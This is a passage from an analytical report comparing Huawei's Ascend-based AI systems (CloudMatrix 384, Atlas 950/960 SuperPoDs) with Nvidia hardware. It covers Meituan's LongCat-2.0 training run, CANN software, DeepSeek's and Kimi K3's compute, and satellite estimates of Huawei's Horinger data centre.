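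The Ascend's links are slower too, but they are fast relative to its computing speed. The 117 MB exchange in the DeepSeek-V3 example takes about 0.30 ms at 0.39 TB/s, while an average layer's arithmetic takes a 910C at least 0.80 ms. On a GB200, the exchange takes 0.13 ms and the arithmetic 0.25 ms. So the Ascend has more time to overlap its communication with its computing.

The 16-bit comparison favors Huawei, though. Blackwell GPUs do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit, so an NVL72 peaks at 360 PFLOP/s in 8-bit. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point format, only 8-bit integers, which Huawei uses for running models. For a mostly 8-bit training run like DeepSeek-V3's, a single NVL72 would have a higher peak than CloudMatrix 384 and draw about a quarter of the power.

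### The energy cost of weaker chips

Dividing power by operations per second gives the energy for each operation:

- CloudMatrix 384: 560,000 watts ÷ (300 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 1.9 picojoules
- NVL72: 145,000 watts ÷ (180 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 0.8 picojoules

A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule. On these figures, Huawei's system needs 2.3 times as much energy per operation as the NVL72. Patel and colleagues put the ratio at 2.5 because they estimate that CloudMatrix draws 4.1 times the power of the NVL72, while the table implies 3.9. If the NVL72 can use 8-bit arithmetic and Huawei's system can't, the ratio rises to about 4.6. Patel and colleagues find a much smaller gap for memory, with CloudMatrix drawing 1.2 times as much power per terabyte.

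For the 60-day Llama 3.1 run at 40% utilisation, a developer would need about 61 CloudMatrix systems drawing 34 MW, or 102 NVL72 racks drawing 15 MW. Over the whole run, the CloudMatrix systems would use 49 gigawatt-hours and the NVL72 racks 21. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra 28 gigawatt-hours would cost about $2.2 million, which is very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a cluster of this size costs.

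Finding enough power is harder for the largest sites. Epoch AI counts a 910C as 0.79 H100s, so matching Colossus 2 as it stood in November 2026 would take almost 1.9 million 910Cs and about 2.7 GW, compared with 1.25 GW for Colossus 2.

In the United States, another 1.5 GW could delay a site by years. According to Patel and colleagues, China has added generating capacity since 2011 equal to that of the entire US grid, and they call Huawei's power disadvantage "relevant but not a limiting factor in China". That seems right for electricity. Because China has plenty of power but few good chips, it makes sense for Huawei to use more power on optical links that get more out of each chip. But plentiful power does not help supply the 1.9 million chips.

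### Sixteen racks and 6,912 optical modules

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of 16 racks. Twelve of them hold 32 chips each, in servers of eight, and the other four hold only switches.

Data passes through two tiers of switches. Each server has seven switch chips on its board, each with 16 links to switches in the communication racks. That makes 112 outgoing links per server and 5,376 across the 48 servers. A server's outgoing links have as much total bandwidth as its chips, so the network is non-blocking. Zuo and colleagues report that bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, and that the extra delay is under a microsecond.

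CloudMatrix 384 has no scale-up cables between servers in the same rack, unlike Nvidia's NVL72, which uses bundles of copper cable. The layout in Huawei's paper shows every scale-up link that leaves a server going to a separate communication rack, so even neighbouring servers exchange data through a switch several racks away. The only scale-up links that stay inside a compute rack connect the chips and switches of a single server, and these are presumably copper tracks on circuit boards. This layout fits the accounts of Patel and colleagues, who describe the system as all optics and no copper, and Xu and colleagues, who also call it fully optical. It contradicts Epoch AI's description of copper within each rack and optical links between racks, which is how Nvidia plans to build its larger domains.

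(The number of optical modules fits this reading. Patel and colleagues count 14 per chip, or 5,376, apparently for the scale-up network alone. Each of the 5,376 links has two ends and carries about 28 GB/s, so a 400-gigabit module can serve roughly two of them. No modules are left over for links inside the servers.)

The system has 6,912 optical modules, including those in the scale-out network. Nvidia announced a similar design in 2022, with 256 H100s and two tiers of switches, but never put it into production. According to Patel and colleagues, the optics and the second tier made it too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. Huawei had more reason to accept those drawbacks, because a domain of 72 Ascends would have less than a third of an NVL72's computing power.

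Reliability is a serious concern with this many modules. Even if each lasted 50 years on average, one of the 6,912 would fail every 63 hours. Across the 61 systems in the Llama example, a module would fail about once an hour, whereas Meta's run was interrupted for any reason only every 3.1 hours. Huawei's network therefore has to route data around a failed link without stopping the job.

Chips in a bigger domain also wait longer for the slowest one. By the formula in Devraj and colleagues' study, going from 72 chips to 384 adds about three-quarters as much waiting as going from eight to 72. The extra waiting affects only groups of chips that span the whole domain, and most jobs can use smaller groups.

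The network performs well in measurements but falls short of its specifications. Zuo and colleagues measured expert-parallel communication in groups of up to 256 dies (each 910C has two). In the largest group, each die sent tokens to their experts at 54 GB/s and returned the results at 103 GB/s, out of a possible 196 GB/s. They describe the drop in bandwidth in large groups as a bottleneck still to be fixed. H800s reached about 40 GB/s in both directions, but over the network between servers, so an NVL72 would have been a more demanding comparison.

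### Announced, shown and deployed

Huawei's next systems come in several sizes, and the one visitors have seen is smaller than the largest. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced the maximum sizes of the Atlas 950 and Atlas 960 in a conference speech in September 2025, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025).

| System | Announced maximum | Shown or described in 2026 | In use |
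|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 chips, 16 racks | (already on sale) | More than 1,000 systems |
| Atlas 950 | 8,192 chips, 160 cabinets | 1,024 chips, 16 cabinets | Some Ascend 950 systems, size and number not given |
| Atlas 960 | 15,488 chips, 220 cabinets | 4,096 chips | None, since the chip is due in 2027 |

Huawei first showed the Atlas 950 publicly in Shanghai in July 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*. The machine on show had 1,024 chips in 16 cabinets, according to 陶 (2026) in *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*. Huawei planned to show the same configuration in Jinan in October, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026). That article's peak of 2 exaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic is for the 1,024-chip machine, although it appears alongside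 the 8,192-chip maximum. The full system would reach 16 exaFLOP/s.

In September 2026, Huawei said that its Ascend 950 SuperPoDs, which it also calls supernodes, had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). These may not be large training systems, because Huawei also sells an air-cooled version with up to 96 chips, and the 950DT, the chip it designed for training, wasn't due until the fourth quarter. There is no public evidence yet that anyone runs an 8,192-chip SuperPoD.

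At the same event, Huawei described an Ascend 960 system with 4,096 chips and up to 8 exaFLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic, as much as the full Atlas 950. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) still lists 15,488 chips for the largest version. Huawei has brought the first 960 chips forward from late 2027 to the first quarter.

Deployment of CloudMatrix-type systems is much better established, although the totals all come from Huawei. It reported more than 300 systems in September 2025, more than 750 by the following summer and more than 1,000 in September 2026. If all of them are full-sized, they hold at least 384,000 chips.

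### Why 8,192 chips are not comparable with 72

Epoch AI notes that the SuperPoDs, unlike CloudMatrix 384 and the NVL72, have hierarchical networks. Bandwidth is high between neighbouring chips but falls with distance because distant chips share fewer links, whereas a non-blocking network gives every chip its full bandwidth to any other.

Huawei published such a design in 2025. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UB-Mesh*, build it up in three levels:

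- A rack holds 64 chips on eight boards. Each chip has direct links to the other seven on its board and to the seven in the same position on the other boards. Data for any other chip in the rack goes through one chip in between.
- A pod holds 16 racks in a four-by-four grid, or 1,024 chips. Each rack has direct links to the three others in its row and the three others in its column.
- A SuperPod joins eight pods through large switches, for a total of 8,192 chips.

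A chip in this design has 72 lanes, of which 16 carry traffic to other racks. That gives each rack 64 × 16 = 1,024 outgoing lanes. The six neighbouring racks take 128 each, which leaves 256 for the pod switches, or four per chip. Huawei advertises 2 TB/s for the Ascend 950, almost certainly a two-way figure, so a chip can send 1 TB/s. If the Atlas 950 divides its lanes in the same way, that bandwidth works out as follows:

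| Where the data goes | Lanes per chip | Bandwidth per chip |
|---|---|---|
| All destinations together | 72 | 1,000 GB/s |
| Other racks | 16 | about 220 GB/s |
| Other pods | 4 | about 56 GB/s |

The quoted 1 TB/s is thus the amount of data that a chip can inject into the network, and most of that can't go to a distant chip. (The finished product may well divide its lanes differently. It has optical links between all its cabinets, for instance, while the paper uses copper cables between the racks of a pod.)

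In the DeepSeek-V3 example, the two trips to the experts and back would take about 0.3 ms at best if the experts were spread over one 64-chip rack. Spreading them evenly over all 8,192 chips would send seven-eighths of the data to other pods and increase the time to about 1.85 ms, not much less than the 2.35 ms over an H100's ordinary network port. Google's torus has a similar weakness.

Huawei's published bandwidth totals don't show how much data the network can carry from one end to the other. Eric Xu said the Atlas 950 has a total bandwidth of 16 PB/s, 62 times that of Nvidia's next rack. That total is 8,192 chips times 2 TB/s each, which is the combined rate at which the chips can send data into the network.

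A fairer comparison is with a cluster of many NVL72 racks, where each Blackwell GPU has only 100 GB/s outside its rack. An Ascend 950 in the design above would have about 220 GB/s outside its rack, even though it does only 1 PFLOP/s of 8-bit arithmetic, less than a quarter of a B200's rate. Developers could therefore train a model quite comfortably on a 1,024-chip pod, as long as they treat it as a well-connected cluster and not as one very large NVL72.

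Huawei gave up on a non-blocking network at this size because of its cost. Liao and colleagues estimate that the network would make up 67% of the cost of a non-blocking system but only 20% of the cost of a hierarchical one, which needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules. Nvidia could build a hierarchical network too, but it has less reason to because 72 of its GPUs can do work that takes Huawei hundreds of chips.

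### Which jobs suit a hierarchy

A hierarchical network suits jobs whose heaviest traffic stays between neighbouring chips. Liao and colleagues analysed the training of an in-house mixture-of-experts model with two trillion parameters. Tensor parallelism and sequence parallelism, which divides a long text among chips, produced 97% of the traffic. Tensor parallelism usually involves only 8 to 64 neighbouring chips. Data parallelism, which spans the whole cluster, produced 1.3%.

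The mix of traffic depends on the model and on how developers divide it. In DeepSeek-V3, exchanges between experts dominated the traffic, but its 16 pipeline stages of 64 GPUs would still map exactly onto a pod of 16 racks with 64 chips each. The expert traffic would stay inside the racks, the pipeline traffic would run between racks, and only the gradients would travel between pods.

In Huawei's simulations, training with the hierarchical network inside each rack reached 93–96% of the speed of a non-blocking one. Doubling the bandwidth between racks from the standard 16 lanes per chip to 32 increased speed by less than 2%, even for very long texts. Jobs that spread many small experts over several racks would strain the hierarchy most, but the simulations provide little evidence about them because the simulated mixture-of-experts models had 16 or 32 experts, while V3 has 256.

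Running finished models may benefit more than training does. A developer can spread a model's experts over hundreds of chips so that each holds only one or two, which makes up for each chip's slowness. The messages between chips are then so small that the number a chip can handle per second matters more than the bandwidth of its links. Zuo and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1, a model built like V3, on CloudMatrix 384 and generated 1,943 tokens per second per chip. DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850 per H800. Huawei's figure comes from a test and DeepSeek's from a live service with uneven demand, so the two aren't strictly comparable, but a 910C in a good system can evidently do about as much of this work as an H800.

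Huawei has not published the most useful figures for assessing training on the SuperPoDs. Epoch AI notes that these omissions include the bisection bandwidth (the rate at which one half of the system can send data to the other half) and the bandwidth between a given pair of chips. Eric Xu's announcement also gave no power figure. It gave a training speed of 4.91 million tokens per second for the full Atlas 950, 17 times that of the 384-chip system, but did not name the model being trained. Since the Atlas 950 has 21 times as many chips, each would train about a fifth more slowly than a 910C in the older system. The network may account for part of the difference, and the 950 chip's processor dies are also 40% smaller than the 910C's.

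### Moving the optics next to the chip

A pluggable optical module sits at the edge of a server, so the electrical signal must cross the circuit board to reach it. Near-packaged optics put the converter on the board beside the chip, which shortens the electrical path to a few centimetres and reduces the power needed to send a signal over it.

The 4,096-chip Ascend 960 system uses this method. TechNode reports that 5,500 of Huawei's Hi-ONE units replace 40,000 ordinary 800-gigabit modules and save more than 550 kW. That is about 134 watts per chip, or 9% of what a 910C and its share of CloudMatrix 384 draw. The reported saving seems a little high. At the usual 15 watts each, 40,000 modules would draw 600 kW, which would leave less than 50 kW for all the replacements. Huawei may have compared its units with modules that draw more power.

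Better reliability could matter more than the power. Liao and colleagues estimate that in a non-blocking cluster of about 8,000 chips, optical links would cause 574 of the 633 network failures a year. Their hierarchical design avoids most of these by using copper for short distances, which raises the estimated time between network failures from 13.8 hours to 98.5. That estimate assumes fewer than two optical failures a year, which looks too low for a design that keeps 7% of the optical modules. If failures fell in proportion to the modules, there would be about 40 a year, and the time between network failures would be about 69 hours. The Atlas 950 uses optical links between all its cabinets, so it can't count on the full benefit of copper and needs optics that fail less often.

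Huawei's Eric Xu claimed that redesigned components had made the company's optical links 100 times more reliable, with a range of more than 200 metres, and that the network detects a fault and switches to another path in around 100 nanoseconds. There are no independent tests of these claims, but some evidence supports the general approach. Meta found that links with co-packaged optics, where the converter sits inside the chip's package, ran about five times as long between failures as links with pluggable modules, according to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026). This is partly because dust can get into the light path of a pluggable module. But technicians can't simply pull out a co-packaged converter and plug in a new one.

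Liao and colleagues' design reserves a smaller share of chips to cover failures than Nvidia's customers do. Each rack has 64 working chips and one spare, which takes over when one of the 64 fails. The spare makes up 1.5% of the rack's chips, while an operator who runs jobs on 64 of the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 holds back 11%.

### Keeping up with faster chips

Eric Xu says Huawei began researching the links between its chips in 2019 and focused on connecting chips because it lacked access to advanced manufacturing. CloudMatrix 384 shows that this approach can work. In 2025 Huawei could offer a single domain with more 16-bit computing power and far more memory than any Nvidia rack, using chips less than a third as fast as Nvidia's.

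Nvidia's chips have since improved faster than Huawei's. In 2025, sixteen Huawei racks had two-thirds more computing power than one Nvidia rack. The 1,024-chip Atlas 950 that Huawei showed in 2026 also fills sixteen cabinets, but it has less computing power than a single Vera Rubin NVL72. Its peak is 2 exaFLOP/s in 4-bit arithmetic, compared with about 2.5 for the Nvidia rack, based on Epoch AI's figure of 35 PFLOP/s per GPU. By Eric Xu's figures, the full Atlas 950 would have 6.7 times the computing power of a Vera Rubin rack, but it takes up 160 cabinets.

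Matching 1,000 of Nvidia's B300s in 4-bit arithmetic takes 6,750 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, and matching 1,000 Rubin GPUs takes 17,500. If Huawei delivers the Ascend 960 early in 2027 with twice the 950's speed, matching the Rubins will take 8,750 chips. A wider domain helps the chips work together, but the buyer still has to obtain that many.

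## Meituan's LongCat-2.0: a training run on 50,000 Chinese accelerators

On June 30, 2026, the Chinese food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat-2.0, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters. Meituan trained it from scratch on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators, almost certainly Huawei Ascends. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* points out that earlier milestones on domestic chips often involved further training of existing models. LongCat-2.0 is therefore the best public evidence of how well Huawei's hardware handles a large pretraining run.

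### How much computing the run took

The model card, Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, gives about 48 billion active parameters per token and more than 35 trillion training tokens. By the six-operations rule:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is three times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 and about a quarter of that used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. Cunningham (2026) gets the same total in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, an analysis for the newsletter Tech Buzz China.

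Putting all 1.6 trillion parameters into the formula would give 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 33 times too high. That would put LongCat-2.0 well above the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold that a 2023 US executive order set for reporting training runs to the government. The run actually used about a tenth of that threshold.

The figure of 48 billion active parameters is an average. Some of the model's experts are "zero-computation" experts, which return a token unchanged. The model can send easy tokens to these, so the number of active parameters varies between 33 and 56 billion. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes an earlier Meituan model that also used such experts.

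Meituan put the duration at more than a month, according to a summary of its technical blog in Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026). It also reported a steady throughput of more than a trillion tokens a day, according to 杨 (2026), in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*. At exactly a trillion a day, 35 trillion tokens take 35 days, so the two statements agree. (The model card's "millions of accelerator-hours" is loose. For 50,000 accelerators, 35 days is 42 million hours.)

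The throughput also shows how much work each accelerator did:

6 × 48 billion × 1 trillion ÷ 86,400 seconds ÷ 50,000 ≈ 67 trillion FLOP/s

By the same formula, each H800 in DeepSeek-V3's run performed about 340 trillion operations per second, five times as many as each of Meituan's accelerators. Meituan's cluster did the work of about 8,400 H100s or 3,700 B200s at 40% utilisation.

### Which chip it was

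Meituan hasn't named its supplier. But it said in a WeChat post that it had used HCCL, Huawei's library for exchanging data between Ascend chips, as reported by Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*. (Two smaller Chinese chip designers, Moore Threads and MetaX, also said their hardware supports the model, according to China Economic Review's *China’s Meituan open-sources AI model built on Chinese chips* (2026). That presumably means their chips can run it.)

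It's less clear which Ascend Meituan used. Meituan said that its accelerators had less memory than the H800's 80 GB. Cunningham concludes that they can't be 910Cs, which have 128 GB, or chips of the 950 series, which have at least 112 GB. He settles on the older 910B, with 64 GB, or something similar, and estimates the length of the run as follows:

1. He assumes 30% utilisation, which Huawei reported for training its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascends.
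2. He assumes that the cluster made progress for 40–75% of the elapsed time and lost the rest to failures, restarts and communication delays.
3. He divides the 10²⁵ FLOP by what one accelerator would then get done in a day. His central estimate is about 1.7 million accelerator-days, or 33 days on 50,000 accelerators.

The 33 days fit Meituan's account well, but the amount of memory doesn't rule out the 910C, which has two 64 GB dies that software treats as separate devices. XYZ Labs reports that other observers inferred the 910C from the 64 GB per die and the speed of the network ports. Meituan's superpods also suggest the 910C, because each contains up to 48 machines and a full CloudMatrix 384 has 48 servers with eight 910Cs in each.

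Meituan most likely used 910Cs and counted each die as an accelerator. The cluster would then have about 25,000 chips, counted as two-die packages. Cunningham's estimate would hardly change, because a 910C die has a peak of about 390 trillion FLOP/s, close to what his calculation implies for a 910B. If Meituan had used 50,000 whole 910Cs, his assumptions would give a run of about 17 days, about half the length Meituan reported.

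On this reading, the accelerators sustained about 17% of their peak, compared with 35% for DeepSeek's H800s by the same formula. DeepSeek's figure is higher partly because it did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit precision, but Meituan's is still low.

(The cluster's size is only approximate too. Informants quoted by GMT8 Press in April put it at 50,000 to 60,000 cards. eesel AI's *LongCat 2.0* notes that Meituan also wrote of "tens of thousands" of superpods, which can't be literally true. If each die counts as one accelerator, 50,000 would fill about 65 superpods.)

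### Working with little memory

Meituan identified memory as its main bottleneck. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state takes up 25.6 terabytes. If a job can use 80% of each accelerator's 64 GB, holding that state requires at least 500 accelerators. The cluster had a hundred times that many, but it was hard to fit each accelerator's share of the weights and activations into 64 GB. Splitting the model into more pieces makes each share smaller but creates more traffic between the pieces.

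According to Tabbit, Meituan saved memory in several ways:

- It divided the optimiser's state among the copies of the model.
- It recomputed some activations during the backward pass.
- Its software automatically moved data elsewhere when an accelerator ran out of memory.
- It used an optimiser called Muon, which keeps one running average for each parameter where the usual choice keeps two.

LongCat-2.0 uses extra memory to save computation. It stores information about sequences of up to five tokens in a table of 135 billion parameters, and looking up entries takes almost no computation. Meituan spread the table over many accelerators and developed a separate form of parallelism for it. It also used the four usual forms and context parallelism, which divides a long text among chips. In Meituan's experiments, the table stopped being useful when it took up more than half of the parameters,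 so the company kept its share below 10%.

Meituan also redesigned the model's attention, the part that relates each token to earlier ones. It built on DeepSeek's sparse attention, which scores all the earlier tokens and then reads only the 2,048 most relevant. The data for these tokens are scattered around the memory, and *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much this slows reading on Meituan's accelerators. Each core can keep about 50 memory requests of 512 bytes in progress, but reading one token's data needs only three, or 6% of them. The data fill only three-quarters of the space in those three requests, so the core gets about 4.5% of the memory's full speed. Training adds another delay, because cores that try to update the same places in memory have to take turns.

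Meituan's version reserves part of the 2,048 for tokens that sit next to each other in memory: the first few in the text and the most recent ones. It also lets neighbouring layers share one selection, so the model doesn't have to score all the earlier tokens again in every layer. In tests on models with 69 and 560 billion parameters, Zan and colleagues found that this worked as well as full attention. They say the method made it possible to train LongCat-2.0 on texts of up to a million tokens with limited computing power.

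### Superpods and overlapping

Fast links connect all the machines within a superpod, and a form of Ethernet connects the superpods to each other. Meituan says this arrangement raised pretraining throughput by about 30%, equivalent to adding 15,000 accelerators to a cluster of 50,000.

A gain of that size is plausible for a mixture-of-experts model because more of the traffic between experts can stay on the fast links. If a superpod is a full CloudMatrix 384, it has about 49 terabytes of memory, enough for LongCat-2.0's entire training state. A developer could then keep each copy of the model inside one superpod and send little except gradients between superpods.

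Meituan also overlapped communication with computation, as DeepSeek had done with DualPipe, but built the overlap into the model's architecture. A shortcut lets other parts of the model keep computing while tokens travel to their experts and back.

Developers with Nvidia hardware also use sparse attention, recomputation and divided optimiser states because they save money on any chip, so not all of these methods are a response to weak chips. The layout of the attention data and the extra effort to save memory are more clearly tied to the hardware Meituan had.

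### What Meituan has not published

Meituan says the run finished without a rollback or an irrecoverable loss spike. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's error, and a rollback is a return to an older checkpoint, usually because of a numerical problem. To prevent both, Meituan wrote operations that give exactly the same result every time they run on the same input, which makes faulty chips easier to spot, and added checks for flipped bits in memory.

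That record is good evidence of numerical stability, but says little about how often the hardware failed. At Llama 3.1's failure rate, a cluster of 50,000 accelerators would be interrupted about once an hour, and a job that resumes each time from its latest checkpoint can still finish without a rollback in Meituan's sense. Meituan reports that it cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and raised utilisation 1.5 times, but it gives no starting point for either. (Cunningham attributes these improvements to Huawei, while the Chinese report credits Meituan's team.)

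To compare the run properly with those on Nvidia chips, one would also need:

- the model of the chip, and whether "accelerator" means a die or a package
- the exact duration
- the utilisation
- the failure rate
- the time lost to checkpoints and restarts

Without the failure rate, it's impossible to tell whether Ascends are as reliable as the Nvidia GPUs in the earlier comparison.

The finished model is good but not at the frontier. Meituan reported a score of 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. But on third-party benchmarks, LongCat-2.0 performs closer to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, according to Cunningham.

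### CANN, Huawei's answer to CUDA

Developers program Nvidia's GPUs through CUDA, a software platform that Nvidia has built up since 2007. CANN is Huawei's equivalent for Ascend chips. It translates models into instructions for the chip and supplies kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication. HCCL, the communication library Meituan used, is the counterpart of Nvidia's NCCL.

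Epoch AI considers CANN far less mature than CUDA and expects Ascend chips to trail Nvidia's by more in practice than their specifications suggest. Its *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that common machine-learning frameworks support Huawei's chip network less well than Nvidia's. Meituan also called the software community around its accelerators "still less developed", in a passage quoted on Hacker News.

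A small community is a problem because the developers who use a platform find its bugs and write fast kernels for it. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded open models on Hugging Face as of May 2026. It found only one notable developer that had disclosed using Ascends for training, the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Many developers don't reveal their hardware, so there are probably others.

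The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute's *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) shows how much software can matter. A team in Shenzhen gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also has 1.6 trillion parameters, further training on 910Cs in CloudMatrix 384 hardware. With the openly available recipe, utilisation was only 11.67%. Communication took up 52% of the time the chips spent running kernels, mostly because of tensor, data and pipeline parallelism. Exchanges between experts took less than 8% of the total because the links were fast.

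Some of the computation was also inefficient. The kernels for ordinary matrix multiplication kept the chip's matrix units more than 90% busy, but those for sparse attention used about a quarter of the computing time and spent most of it moving data. After the team changed how it divided the model, shifted some work between the accelerators and their host processors, and rewrote slow kernels with the help of an AI agent, utilisation rose to 34.22%.

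That's higher than the 31% the Swiss team got from its Nvidia GPUs on Alps, though that team used a much larger cluster and a different model. A skilled team can therefore get a respectable share of an Ascend's peak performance, but a developer who starts with the available software may get only a third as much. AI agents that write kernels should make this optimization cheaper.

### DeepSeek's attempts

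DeepSeek has had more trouble with Ascends than Meituan has. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a planned model, R2, on them but could not complete a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

Progress since then is unclear. DeepSeek had optimised V4 for Ascends by the time it released a preview in April 2026, and Reuters later reported that some of the training ran on Ascends. Shen, however, reports that V4-Pro used domestic chips only for inference. Both reports could be nearly right if the Ascends were used only for post-training.

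In July, a transcript of a private investor meeting leaked. In it, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators was equivalent to 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs. Cunningham calculates that the Huawei chips could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training. He finds no evidence that DeepSeek pretrained V4 on them, and thinks that both DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, still keep their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

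### A run the size of Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a stronger model than LongCat-2.0 and took more computing to train. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, as LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) confirms, and uses 104 billion of them per token. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used, so Cunningham borrows LongCat's 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 104 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

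(Cunningham gives 2.4 × 10²⁵, about a tenth more than the formula.)

He then estimates how long such a run would take on Huawei's new training chip, the Ascend 950DT:

| Cluster | Time for the main run |
|---|---|
| 27,000 Ascend 950DTs | 90 days |
| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 49 days |
| 81,000 Ascend 950DTs | 30 days |
| 50,000 Nvidia GB300s | about 5 days |

On these figures, 50,000 of Huawei's chips do the work of about 5,000 GB300s, which would fit in 70 NVL72 racks.

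The 49 days is Cunningham's central estimate, and his range is 33 to 146 days, depending on utilisation and the time lost to failures. The central estimate implies that each 950DT sustains about 11% of its peak 8-bit rate. LongCat's accelerators probably reached 17%, which would shorten the run to about 33 days, but those accelerators were probably using 16-bit arithmetic, which is easier to keep stable. If Moonshot used twice as much text as Meituan, every time in the table would double.

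The estimate also leaves out experiments and post-training, and Cunningham thinks the main run may account for a fifth or less of the total. If so, the whole programme would take at least eight months on 50,000 chips. He concludes that 50,000 to 100,000 950-generation chips, available for much of a year, could support it. They would all need to be the same kind, because accelerators from different Chinese makers use different software and links and don't easily work together on one model. Other makers' chips could still handle many of the smaller experiments.

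### Why the gap is wider in training

Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one of Nvidia's is reasonable for serving models, but Cunningham finds a much larger gap in training. He compares the GB300 with the 950DT on four measures:

| Measure | GB300's advantage |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 times |
| Text generated when serving models | 2.9–3.3 times |
| Peak arithmetic in the same number format | about 5 times |
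| Training actually done | 8–10 times |

A model generates its answer one token at a time. For every token, the chip has to read the active parameters from memory, and it does only a little arithmetic with each one. A server can process several users' requests together to do more arithmetic per read, but memory often remains the limit. Huawei's chips come closer to Nvidia's in memory than in other respects, so they do relatively well at generating tokens. Cunningham estimates that the 950DT uses about as much energy per generated token as the GB300.

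In training, the model processes thousands of tokens at once, so a chip can use each parameter many times after reading it. The main limit is then arithmetic speed, where the GB300 has a fivefold advantage.

The remaining factor of about two comes from how much of their peak the chips achieve. One slow or broken machine can hold up a whole training run, whereas a service for users runs on many separate copies of the model, so a fault in one leaves the rest working. This factor is the least certain part of the estimate, since no one has published failure rates for a large Ascend cluster. But LongCat's accelerators achieved 17% of their peak, about half the share that DeepSeek got from its H800s, so a factor of two seems about right.

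Reinforcement learning is closer to serving than to pretraining, because the model spends most of the time generating attempts. A developer with both kinds of chip can use Ascends to serve users and generate attempts, and keep its Nvidia GPUs for pretraining. A developer with only Ascends also has to use them for pretraining, the task they are weakest at.

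## Huawei's Horinger data centre: how many chips China can supply

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In late 2026 it had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s and 170 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The world's largest site had reached that level in August 2024. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts Horinger at 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, based on Colossus 2's June figure. With the November figure, the share is 5.5%.

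### Counting chips from a satellite

Cottier and Bye work out the number of chips indirectly, mainly from satellite images:

1. They look for buildings with a lot of cooling equipment, because AI servers can produce more than ten times as much heat per rack as ordinary ones. Horinger has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They exclude the North zone, which has few cooling towers, and that leaves four finished buildings.
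2. From the type, size and number of cooling units, they calculate how much heat the buildings can get rid of. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so this gives the most IT power the buildings can support, 286 MW.
3. They check which buildings are running. One image shows water vapour above a cooling tower. In others the fans have coloured "ghosts", which means the blades are moving. Three buildings were running by August 2026.
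4. They allow for empty racks. About 76% of the racks in the area reportedly hold equipment, which gives 170 MW for the three buildings.
5. They fill the racks with whatever chips Huawei was selling four months before each building opened, and get about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

The images can't show which chips are inside, and each step adds some error. Cottier and Bye give a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even the top of that range is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's November capacity.

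The count implies 1.5 kW per chip, the same as in CloudMatrix 384. This isn't a fully independent check, because any such estimate has to assume some power per chip. The count also implies that Horinger took about 11% of the 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, a plausible share for one of the company's main sites.

| Date | Buildings running | H100-equivalents | IT power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
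| June 2025 | 1 | 19,000 | 42 MW | $1.6 billion |
| May 2026 | 2 | 41,000 | 87 MW | $3.3 billion |
| Aug 2026 | 3 | 81,000 | 170 MW | $6.4 billion |
| Dec 2026 (expected) | 4 | 104,000 | 216 MW | $8.2 billion |
| Early 2028 (projected) | 5 | 141,000 | 351 MW | $13.3 billion |

Horinger needs about 2.1 kW of power and costs about $79,000 per H100-equivalent, both roughly two and a half times the figures for Colossus 2. The fifth building will probably hold Ascend 950s and need more power, about 3.6 kW per H100-equivalent.

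The site is still large enough to train a strong model. If its 910Cs worked as fast as Meituan's probably did, they could do the computing for the main training run of a model like Kimi K3 in about 18 days. That assumes they could all work on one job, but the campus probably serves many customers.

### Is Horinger typical?

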